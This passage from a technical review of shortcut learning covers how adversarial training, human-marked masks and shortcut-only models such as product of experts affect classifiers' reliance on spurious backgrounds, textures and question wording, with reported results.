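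Noise tests showed a similar difference between the norms. On RIVAL10, a dataset with ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made networks less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise on the background. On the 1,000-class version of Salient ImageNet, only l2 training clearly did so. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that spurious features are smaller in scale when there are many similar classes, because a smaller change is enough to make a background fit another class. This would agree with their theory, but they did not measure the scales.

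Adversarial training might make networks worse on all unfamiliar pictures, so they also compared two kinds of shift. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to ImageNet pictures, which degrades both object and background but doesn't change which backgrounds objects appear against. ObjectNet consists of photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of ordinary ImageNet accuracy across the networks, but on ObjectNet that fraction was lower for the adversarially trained networks.

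This fits a greater reliance on backgrounds, although ObjectNet also changes how the object itself appears. ImageNet-9 isolates the effect of backgrounds better because it pastes objects onto different ones. Further tests on a wider ResNet and five other architectures supported the main pattern, but in some cases l-infinity training reduced the background gap, which the linear theory cannot explain.

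A spurious feature can also make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures by raising one colour channel by a quarter of its range. Most pictures from the first five classes became redder and most from the other five greener, while a minority received the opposite tint. They trained ResNet-18s in the ordinary way on datasets with different majority-to-minority ratios, up to 19 to 1, and attacked the networks on test pictures with the same tints.

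Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest links was up to four times as large under attack as on clean pictures. The size of the tint probably explains this. At a quarter of the range, or about 64/255, it is eight times the usual l-infinity budget, so an attacker can do little to hide it. Changing the brightness instead of the colour had a similar effect, as did natural backgrounds. In nearly all cases, networks trained and tested on ImageNet-9 pictures with backgrounds from the right class gained more accuracy under attack than on clean pictures.

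These results contradict the general claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious correlations. Relying on a strong tint or a broad stretch of water can make a network more robust as long as the correlation holds. Robust accuracy measured on ordinary test pictures includes that benefit.

### When l-infinity training reduces the reliance

In January 2026, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* offered a possible explanation for why l-infinity training sometimes helps. In its model the core feature is noisy, so even the best ordinary classifier also relies on the spurious one. Perturbations can therefore reduce that reliance as well as increase it.

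The model has two labels and two features, and two quantities describe the data. The first is the severity of the bias: the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 50% the feature is useless. The second is each feature's separability, which measures how far apart the two classes lie relative to the spread within each class:

m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

Here μ is the feature's average for one class (the other class has −μ), and Σ describes the spread. For a single number with mean 2, raising the variance from 1 to 4 lowers m from 4 to 1.

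Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes with the classifier at every step. The study therefore uses a two-stage proxy:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Perturb every training example by one step along that classifier's gradient, in the direction that makes the correct label less likely.
3. Train a second classifier on the perturbed examples with their correct labels.
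4. Compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

Both l2 and l-infinity perturbations lowered accuracy on the balanced test data when the bias was severe and the spurious feature was more separable than the core one. But l-infinity perturbations raised accuracy over a wide range of separabilities when the bias was moderate, and even under severe bias when the core feature was more separable.

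The formula for the second classifier suggests why. If each feature is a single number with variance 1, its weights after an l-infinity perturbation are proportional to

core: μ₁ − ε, spurious: c · μ₂ − ε

The factor c discounts the spurious feature for the examples in which it contradicts the label, and c is smaller when the bias is weaker. The perturbation subtracts the same amount from both weights, so the smaller one loses a larger proportion. If μ₁ is 2, c · μ₂ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the weights fall to 1.9 and 0.4, and the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight falls from 25% to 21%. If μ₁ is 1 and c · μ₂ is 1.5, with the same ε, the ratio rises from 150% to 156%. The full solution also lets c change, so these figures show only part of the effect. An l2 perturbation subtracts more from the larger weight, so it does not favour the stronger feature in this way.

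Experiments on artificial data with two features matched the theory, both for the two-stage proxy and for training that renewed the perturbations at every step. But all the classifiers were linear, and the main results use a perturbation budget of 0.01, compared with feature means between 0.5 and 3. In the proxy, no attacks are made against the second classifier. The study includes no photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a bird or a lake is in a real network. The conditions it identifies plausibly explain why l-infinity training had mixed effects on the ResNets, but they cannot yet be used to predict its effect on a new dataset.

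### Shape, texture and background

Other researchers have found that adversarially trained networks classify more by shape and less by texture, which sounds like the opposite of relying on backgrounds. The evidence usually comes from the cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the network's answers that match either the shape ("cat") or the texture ("elephant"), its shape bias is the fraction that match the shape.

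Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared three ordinary ImageNet networks with versions that they had adversarially trained at an l2 budget of 3. The average shape bias was about 25% for the ordinary networks and 67% for the robust ones. They also altered photographs that both versions of a network had originally classified correctly. For the ResNet-50, the results were as follows:

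| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shape bias on cue-conflict pictures | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy on black-and-white pictures | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Accuracy on pictures cut into squares and shuffled | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C corruptions | 56.9% | 48.8% |

The robust network performed better on images without texture and worse on images without shape. Shuffling also breaks up the background, so the shuffling test alone does not show which shapes mattered. However, Chen and colleagues found that individual units in the robust networks tended to detect simpler patterns, such as colours and textures, rather than whole objects. Classifying mainly by shape therefore does not mean that a network has units for beaks or wings.

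Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested robust ResNets from the same public collection that Moayeri and colleagues used. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 17.4% of cue-conflict pictures, compared with 44.0% after l2 training, 43.1% after l-infinity training and 77.6% for people. Shape answers and reliance on backgrounds therefore both increase in the same family of networks.

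Gavrikov and colleagues explain the shape-based answers by spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness changes across a picture. Fine textures consist mostly of high frequencies, which small perturbations can disrupt, while an object's overall form depends on low ones. A network attacked during training should therefore learn to rely on low frequencies. If it does, it would also rely more on backgrounds such as a broad lake or a stretch of sky.

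But frequency is probably not the whole explanation. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to pictures in one frequency band at a time and measured how much it hindered 14 people and 76 networks. People relied on a narrow band, while the networks' bands were two to four times as wide. Adversarial training widened the networks' bands further, which a simple shift to low frequencies would not easily explain. Robust networks are therefore less like people in bandwidth, even if they choose shape more often.

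The size of the shape preference is disputed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many cue-conflict pictures are hard even for people to recognise. The shape-bias score is also only a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can rise when a network gets worse at textures, even if it gets no better at shapes.

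Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate shape and texture pictures that people recognise more reliably, and scored networks by how highly they ranked the correct class. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, close to neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. Twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed no significant change in preference on the new test (p = 0.489), although they had shown a large shift towards shape on the cue-conflict test. Adversarial training also did not increase their use of either cue.

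This weakens the claim that robust networks have learnt more about shape, but does not disprove it. Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to favour neither cue and treated agreement with that expectation as a sign that their test works, so their result is not fully independent evidence. Chen and colleagues' silhouette and black-and-white results also do not depend on style transfer. The safest reading is that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine texture but may not make them better at recognising shapes.

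A network can come to rely less on texture but more on backgrounds. Suppose an ordinary network draws 60% of its evidence for "water bird" from the plumage, 20% from the bird's outline and 20% from the water. If adversarial training removes the plumage evidence and leaves the other two in proportion, the outline and the water each supply half. A cue-conflict test, which sets shape against texture, would show a shift towards shape, while a background swap would show that the network depends more on the water. The cue-conflict test cannot detect that dependence, because it compares only two cues and style transfer repaints the background along with the object. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that the test measures which cue determines the classification when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on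 each.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, got a different result when they set shape against scene. They used pictures in which the parts of a natural scene together form a large, simple shape that people recognise easily, and plotted the internal representations of several networks to see which pictures each network treated as similar. The adversarially trained network, like the ordinary one, grouped the pictures mainly by scene rather than shape.

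## Regularisers guided by human marks of what matters

Adversarial training and ordinary gradient penalties apply the same rule to every pixel, so they cannot favour a bird over the lake behind it. A person can show which pixels matter by marking either the object or the region unrelated to the label in each training picture. Training can then penalise the network for being sensitive to the irrelevant region, or alter that region while keeping the label the same.

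### Penalising gradients inside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the gradient version. Their mask A is 1 for each input value that should not affect the prediction and 0 elsewhere. The loss for one picture is

L(θ, x, y) + λ₁ · sum over d of ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d [ sum over k of log p_k(x) ] )² + λ₂ · (sum of squared weights)

The middle term penalises the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all labels, but only where A is 1. A mask of zeros removes this term, and a mask of ones makes it an unrestricted gradient penalty. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant inputs, because gradients should often be small when a network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

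One test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training pictures (255 − 25y for digit y) but is random in the test pictures. A small network had 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in testing. The same network had 96% test accuracy when trained on plain digits. With masks over the squares, test accuracy returned to the level for plain digits.

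Masks also worked on breast-tumour data to which Ross and colleagues had added unrelated iris measurements that predicted the label. Removing the iris measurements from the test set lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network trained with masks over them.

The penalty strength λ₁ is hard to tune, because using a shortcut improves a network's score on held-out pictures that contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss.

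With only two labels, the formula can also miss a network's reliance on the masked region. If p is the probability of one label and m is the difference between the two scores, the gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) · ∇m. At p = 0.5 this is zero, however strongly the masked region affects the scores. That may be one reason why Chang, Adam and Goldenberg got poor results from the original penalty in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*. They penalised the gradient of the correct label's score instead.

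### Core risk minimisation

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, mark the core region and add random noise z everywhere else:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x + z × (1 − c), y) ]

The mask c is close to 1 on core features and close to 0 elsewhere. For pictures without a mask, c is 1 everywhere, which gives ordinary training. This default is useful because context can be evidence. A flame may be so bright that the matchstick is unrecognisable, but it still suggests that a matchstick is there.

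Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on about a million ImageNet pictures with such masks. The networks overfitted to the noise and lost clean accuracy, so leaving the noise out of randomly selected batches worked better. The researchers also tried penalising the loss gradient g outside the core region, using the squared l2 length of (1 − c) × g, where c is the core mask. They reported relative core sensitivity, which is the gap between the two noisy accuracies divided by the largest gap possible for a network with the same average of the two.

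| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise outside the core | Accuracy with noise on the core | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% | 0.69 |
| Gradient penalty outside the core | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% | 0.63 |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% | 0.76 |

Combining the penalty with noise during training raised accuracy under background noise by almost 12 points without reducing clean accuracy. The penalty alone did little, and the effect of noise alone varied widely between runs. However, the test uses the same kind of noise as the training, so a network could learn to tolerate noisy backgrounds and still treat a clean lake as evidence for a water bird.

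Chang and colleagues ran a more independent check by swapping real backgrounds. On ImageNet-9 pictures with backgrounds from the wrong class, accuracy was 47.5% after ordinary training, 48.5% with a penalty on gradients outside the object, and 53.3% after training on extra pictures with shuffled background pixels. On Waterbirds pictures with the usual backgrounds reversed, the penalty raised accuracy from 76.1% to 77.6%, while training on extra pictures with random backgrounds raised it to 80.7%.

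They also removed the bird, filled the hole with plausible background and trained the network not to give the original label. This raised accuracy to 85.6%, or 90.6% when combined with random backgrounds and the gradient penalty. Accuracy on the usual backgrounds fell from 98.4% to 94.8%, as one would expect from a network that no longer benefits from them. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, though, the gradient penalty slightly outperformed each kind of altered picture used alone.

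### Confining the attack to the irrelevant region

An attack can replace the random noise. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, use this objective:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + α · max over δ of L(θ, x + δ × m, y) ], with no entry of δ larger than κ

Here m is 1 on the irrelevant region and 0 elsewhere, and α sets the weight of the attacked pictures. The inner maximum is the same as in adversarial training, except that the attacker can change only the irrelevant region.

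The budget κ has to be large enough to erase a visible shortcut. On a version of Decoy MNIST, accuracy on the worst class was 13.6% after training with a budget of 0.1, in the units of the network's inputs, and 51.4% with a budget of 3.

Heo and colleagues approximate the maximum in three ways:

- **Random noise** replaces the maximum with the average loss over several random changes to the region. This is simple, but typical changes may do far less damage than the worst one.
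- **Projected gradient descent** takes seven attack steps inside the region. It finds much more harmful changes, though not necessarily the most harmful.
- **Interval bounds** give every irrelevant input a range from κ below its value to κ above it, and compute layer by layer a range that must contain each score. Training then uses the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest for the others. If the correct score lies between 2 and 5 and a rival's between 1 and 3, the loss treats them as 2 and 3. The bounds hold for every change within the budget, but the method works poorly on large networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend it only for those with fewer than four layers.

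### Local penalties and many irrelevant features

A gradient penalty applies only at the training images, so a network can satisfy it and still depend on the shortcut. In Decoy MNIST, the squares have shades of 255, 230, 205 and so on. If a network's output is flat near each of these shades but changes between them, its gradient with respect to the square's pixels is zero on every training image, yet it can still use the shade to predict the digit.

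A strong penalty on the weights would smooth out the jumps, but it would also make the network less sensitive to the digit. In a two-dimensional example from Heo and colleagues, a gradient penalty made the decision boundary correct near each training point but left it curved overall. Only strong smoothing straightened it, whereas interval bounds gave a nearly straight boundary without smoothing.

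Their theoretical argument uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions of adjustable smoothness. After robust training, a change of δ in the irrelevant input moves the output by at most

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ 2 · C · r · δ_max · f_max

The number r is larger for functions that vary more quickly, δ_max is the largest input change, and f_max is the largest output. C is the greatest distance, along the irrelevant input, from any point to the nearest point with a low loss, so it is smaller when training covers that input better. If attacks during training cover every shade of grey, C is close to zero, and the bound is small even for a quickly varying function. In the corresponding result for gradient penalties, robustness requires a small r, which smooths the function in every direction.

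Robust training has trouble when there are many irrelevant inputs. Suppose that D irrelevant inputs all equal the correct answer y during training, while the one relevant input equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds random noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant input. The best linear predictor then weights each input by the inverse of its noise variance:

relevant input: K / (D + K), each irrelevant input: 1 / (D + K)

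With K = 10 and D = 90, the relevant input gets a weight of 10/100, or 0.1. Each irrelevant input gets 0.01, but their weights add up to 0.9, because averaging 90 noisy copies of the answer cancels most of the noise. With a single irrelevant input, the relevant input would get 0.91.

This proposition covers only random noise. Noise in the irrelevant inputs typically changes the predictor's output by about 0.095, whereas an attacker who raises all 90 of them by 1 changes it by 0.9. An exact worst-case attack would therefore still reveal that the predictor depends on these inputs. Heo and colleagues attribute the other solvers' weakness to the difficulty of finding the worst change in so many dimensions.

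### Results of the masked attacks

Heo and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets. Their version of Decoy MNIST is harder than the original because the part that reveals the label fills half of each picture. The plant photographs show healthy and diseased leaves, and the test replaces their backgrounds with an average colour. In the skin photographs, half of the non-cancerous cases include a colourful patch. The Salient ImageNet column gives relative core sensitivity for six classes, and the other columns give accuracy on the worst class or group.

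| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 0.48 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 0.53 |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | not tested |
| Projected gradient descent | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 0.59 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | not tested |
| Projected gradient descent and penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 0.65 |
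| Interval bounds and penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | not tested |

Combining the gradient penalty with interval bounds made by far the most difference on Decoy MNIST, where every pixel in the irrelevant half of the picture helps to reveal the label. Each method corrected the other's failure there. The gradient penalty alone reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had flattened both. With interval bounds alone, the decoy's gradient was only 5% of the digit's, but it was 6.7 in size.

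On Salient ImageNet, the gradient penalty alone lowered clean accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while combining it with projected gradient descent gave 94.6%. On the skin photographs, Heo and colleagues found that this combination took seven times as long as ordinary training. Interval bounds with the penalty took 3.5 times as long.

The skin results look less favourable when broken down by type of picture. The combination with projected gradient descent raised accuracy on non-cancerous pictures without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it on cancerous pictures from 79.6% to 70.4%, a trade-off that a clinic might not accept.

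The networks also still used the patches. When Heo and colleagues painted over them, accuracy on those non-cancerous pictures fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with projected gradient descent, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with interval bounds, though both figures varied greatly between runs.

Chang and colleagues had earlier tried a one-step attack on the background, which helped slightly on the wildlife photographs but lowered accuracy on the reversed Waterbirds backgrounds from 76.1% to 69.3%. This may be because the direction of a one-step attack depends on the correct label, so the network may learn to read the label from the perturbation.

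### Leaving the object out of the attack

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, also keep the attack away from the object, but for a different purpose. They want the network to keep using fragile details such as fine plumage, which ordinary adversarial training would discourage. With a map M that is 1 on salient pixels, each training perturbation δ becomes

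δ′ = δ × (1 − M)

On a dataset of 200 bird species, the maps came either from outlines people drew or from an adversarially trained network. The network's maps mark the smallest set of input values that accounts for half of the total gradient. For CIFAR-10, all the maps came from the network, so those results do not test human guidance. Training used a perturbation budget of 8/255, and in testing AutoAttack could alter any part of the image.

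| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 74.39% | 68.33% | 49.59% | 28.40% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Network's maps | 82.34% | 77.69% | 60.15% | 35.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Adversarial | 83.85% | 80.07% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Network's maps | 86.07% | 81.26% | 63.04% | 36.50% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 34.63% | 27.79% | 13.37% | 4.59% |
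| Birds, ResNet-50 | Human outlines | 52.28% | 42.65% | 19.55% | 5.04% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Network's maps | 57.21% | 43.97% | 13.67% | 1.64% |

Clean accuracy rose in every case, including by almost 18 points on bird images with human-drawn outlines. The claim of better robust accuracy is less well supported, because the WideResNet lost 9 points at 8/255 and the ResNet-18 improved on a weak baseline. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got 42.05% from a small adversarially trained network at the same budget.

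It's also doubtful that the benefit comes from protecting the object. Redgrave and Czajka included a method that does nearly the opposite, reducing the attack budget outside the important regions. On CIFAR-10 it gave the ResNet-18 79.99% clean accuracy and 34.89% at 8/255, almost as good as protecting the salient pixels. On the birds, a method that uses no maps and trains on the mildest perturbations that still cause a mistake reached 53.19% and 5.60%, slightly better than the human outlines. Much of the benefit may come from weaker attacks during training. A comparison with random maps of the same size would help settle this.

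There is also little reason to expect such training to remove a dependence on backgrounds, because a perturbation of 8/255 can disrupt a faint pattern in the water but is too small to hide the lake.

### The cost and quality of masks

Drawing a mask for every picture is laborious and may not be necessary. Singla and colleagues got over a million masks from crowd workers' judgements of only 5,000 network features. Workers confirmed that about 95% of these features marked the same visual pattern across many pictures. Ross and colleagues found that 50 annotated examples, or 0.2% of a toy dataset, were enough to change which rule a network learnt, provided every training batch included some of them.

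*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods that use such feedback. On Decoy MNIST, the penalty of Ross and colleagues needed only a few dozen masks. It raised accuracy by 19.9 points with correct masks and by 19.6 with incomplete ones. On a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the gains were 31.1 and 24.2 points.

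They also supplied arbitrary masks as a control. On Decoy MNIST, these raised accuracy by only 3.3 points with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. But with CDEP, which penalises a different measure of each region's contribution, arbitrary masks raised it by 17.8 points and correct ones by 18.2. Nearly all of CDEP's improvement on that dataset therefore came from something other than the human information, so any method of this kind needs the same control.

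### Saliency and accuracy in medical images

Masks seem especially suitable for medicine, where experts can mark the relevant anatomy and hospitals differ in their equipment. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one collection of X-rays and 10% from another, and the test set reversed the proportions. For pneumonia, they did the same with two views of the chest.

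The table gives AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how well the largest input gradients coincide with the marked region. Feature matching penalises differences between the network's internal features for the original picture and for a copy in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled.

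| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Only pictures with shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Feature matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the score difference | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

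In an artificial task with a clearly separate shortcut, accuracy rose with the overlap between saliency maps and human marks. For pneumonia, the network with the most overlap did no better than guessing, and the most accurate network had less overlap than the ordinary one. Viviano and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an unreliable way to diagnose shortcut learning.

Removing whole squares of the picture and measuring how much the scores changed also showed a weak relation, so the weakness does not seem to come from the input gradient measuring only the effect of small changes. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs. When backgrounds conflicted with the labels, the focus of the saliency map explained 40% of the variation in accuracy between models on ImageNet-9, but only 8% on Waterbirds. A very strong gradient penalty on Waterbirds gave the best-focused maps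 but lowered accuracy on reversed backgrounds to 72.4%.

The X-ray results are a stronger objection to judging networks by their maps than to using masks in training. Feature matching more than tripled the AUC for pneumonia, regardless of how the maps looked. But when the view did not predict the disease, feature matching lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.60. Viviano and colleagues also caution that their datasets were small and the shifts between training and testing large.

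A network can even satisfy a penalty on one kind of map without changing much on another. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly maps highlighted the decoy squares after training with Ross and colleagues' penalty. The score fell from 23.1% to zero for input gradients, which the penalty targets, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME, which estimates importance by hiding parts of the picture.

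### Shortcuts that the marks miss

A network penalised for using one marked shortcut can still use others. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised attention to the coloured patches in skin photographs, saliency maps showed that the network was using the dark corners of the pictures, which nobody had marked. Test accuracy did not improve (88.1%, compared with 88.4% for ordinary training).

If people mark the whole object, they don't have to list every shortcut outside it. But a network rewarded for attending to the marked region can still use other regions too. On the clothing pictures with decoys, one such reward gave 58.2% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training.

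Marks of either kind fail if the spurious cue lies on the object itself. An X-ray machine may change the contrast of the heart and lungs as well as the edges of the picture, and a mask around the lungs does not remove that cue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes this problem in a test set of clothing pictures, where the shortcut can be a coloured patch, a background or a tint over the whole image. A mask can separate the clothing from the patch or the background, but not from the tint.

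Some methods look for shortcuts without human marks. Ross and colleagues trained a series of networks, penalising each wherever the earlier ones had their largest gradients. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy achieved on plain digits, but a later one partly relied on the grey squares again. A person therefore still has to choose among the networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) presents a method that maps shortcut-related regions and reduces their contribution when the network classifies new pictures. This improved worst-group performance.

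*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) does not use pixel locations, so it could in principle help with tints. It compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, then penalises the classifier's sensitivity to each number in proportion to that number's correlation with the label. Core features also correlate with the label, so the method seems to depend on shortcuts having the stronger correlation in the training data.

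## Training against a second model that knows only the shortcut

"Adversarial" training can also mean training a main network against a second one, without perturbing the inputs. The second network receives little besides a shortcut, and training discourages the main network from relying on whatever the second one can use. This method suits shortcuts that nobody can mark on a picture, such as the wording of a question.

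### An opposing branch in visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it. The model can answer many questions fairly well without the picture. If "tennis" is the usual answer to training questions that begin "What sport", a model can score well on such questions by always answering "tennis". The VQA-CP dataset exposes this shortcut because the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For sports questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training but "skiing" in the test.

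Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, add a small branch that predicts the answer from the question alone. The branch and the main model share a question encoder, which turns the question into a list of numbers q. Each training step works as follows:

1. The main model combines q with the picture and predicts an answer, with loss L_main.
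2. The branch predicts an answer from q alone, with loss L_branch.
3. The branch's own weights change to lower L_branch.
4. The encoder's weights change to lower L_main and raise L_branch.

The whole objective is

minimise over the main model, maximise over the branch: L_main − λ · L_branch

Step 4 only requires multiplying the branch's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder, a technique called gradient reversal. Because the branch keeps learning, it isn't enough for the encoder to make the information unreadable to one fixed version of the branch.

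The effect on the encoder depends heavily on λ. Suppose one encoder weight receives a gradient of 0.3 from the main loss and 0.5 from the branch's loss. With λ = 0.15, the total is 0.3 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.225, so the weight still moves in the direction that helps the main task. With λ = 1, the total is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the weight moves the other way. When λ is high, the encoder loses even the information that a "What color" question should be answered with a colour.

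Some expectations are also reasonable, such as "blue" as a first guess for the colour of the sky, as long as the picture can override them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore add a second term, which rewards the encoder when the branch is uncertain and the main model, which also uses the picture, is confident. They tested both terms on two existing models, the Stacked Attention Network (SAN) and the more accurate Bottom-Up and Top-Down model (UpDn). The last column gives results on VQA v2, a standard dataset where the usual answers are the same in training and testing.

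| Model | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA-CP v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 24.96% | 38.35% | 21.74% | 52.41% |
| SAN with branch | 27.24% | 54.50% | 16.33% | 52.18% |
| SAN with branch and confidence term | 33.29% | 56.65% | 26.02% | 52.31% |
| UpDn | 39.74% | 42.27% | 46.05% | 63.48% |
| UpDn with branch and confidence term | 41.17% | 65.49% | 35.48% | 62.75% |

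The encoder lost information about the answer. A question-only model reached 24.84% on the training set with the ordinary SAN's encoding, but the question-only branch reached only 13.85% with the regularised SAN's. UpDn's overall gain of 1.4 points, however, combines a rise of 23 points on yes/no questions with a fall of almost 11 points on questions with neither yes/no nor numerical answers. VQA-CP has no validation set, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose the strengths of both terms using test results.

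Grand and Belinkov (2019) re-examined the method in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* and found less favourable results. They added an opposing branch, without the confidence term, to another version of UpDn. Test accuracy on the older and more biased VQA-CP v1 rose from 37.87% to 45.69%, but accuracy on held-out questions with the same usual answers as the training set fell from 65.79% to 46.94%.

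The reversed gradients also made training unstable, and many runs with a large λ failed because the gradients exploded. On VQA-CP v2, the branch at first lowered test accuracy from 38.80% to 36.33%. Leaving it out for the first 2,000 steps and gradually strengthening it over the next 4,000 raised accuracy to 42.33%, but accuracy on held-out questions similar to the training data was still almost 11 points below the baseline. The missing confidence term may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

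Some errors show what the encoder had lost. One regularised model answered "beach" to a question that called for an animal, and another error came from ignoring that mustard is usually yellow.

Even the gains on yes/no questions are hard to interpret. In VQA-CP v1, about 90% of training questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "no", and the test set reverses this. The branch raised accuracy on these questions from 16.75% to 93.41%. Grand and Belinkov take the yes/no results as a sign that the model had partly learnt to answer without relying on the usual answers. But a model that had learnt to say "yes" to such questions would also do well, so a test with random rather than reversed correlations would be more informative.

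### Multiplying by a shortcut-only model

The product of experts keeps the second model but reverses its role. Instead of opposing the main model, it supplies the shortcut's contribution during training, so that the main model has no need to learn it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a model that can use only the shortcut. They then freeze it, multiply its probability b for each class c by the main model's probability p, and rescale the products to add up to 1:

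joint probability of c = p(c) · b(c) / sum over all classes k of p(k) · b(k)

Training applies the usual loss to the joint probability but updates only the main model. At test time, the main model works alone.

Suppose there are two classes, and the shortcut model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 while the main model gives it 0.5. The joint probability of the right class is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. With cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the main model's logit for the right class (its score before conversion to a probability) is 1 minus the probability of that class. The gradient is 0.1 here, compared with 0.5 if the main model were trained alone. If the shortcut model instead gives the right class 0.1, the joint probability is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.9.

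The pushes from examples where the shortcut is right and examples where it is wrong can cancel exactly. If the shortcut points to class A and is right 90% of the time, the average push towards A is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Without the shortcut model, it would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. Learning the shortcut then doesn't lower the main model's loss, but learning other evidence that identifies the 10% of exceptions still can.

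The multiplication follows from probability theory if the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known, and if all classes are equally common. Real shortcuts often violate the first condition. Clark and colleagues therefore also let the main model set a weight g(x) for each example:

log joint probability = log p(c) + g(x) · log b(c) + constant

A model can set g to zero and learn the shortcut itself, so another version adds a penalty that discourages this.

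### The language-inference experiments

The main tests used natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training set, MNLI, when two sentences share many words, one often follows from the other. But "the dog chased the cat" doesn't imply "the cat chased the dog". The test set, HANS, consists of pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The shortcut-only model was a linear classifier given five measures of word overlap.

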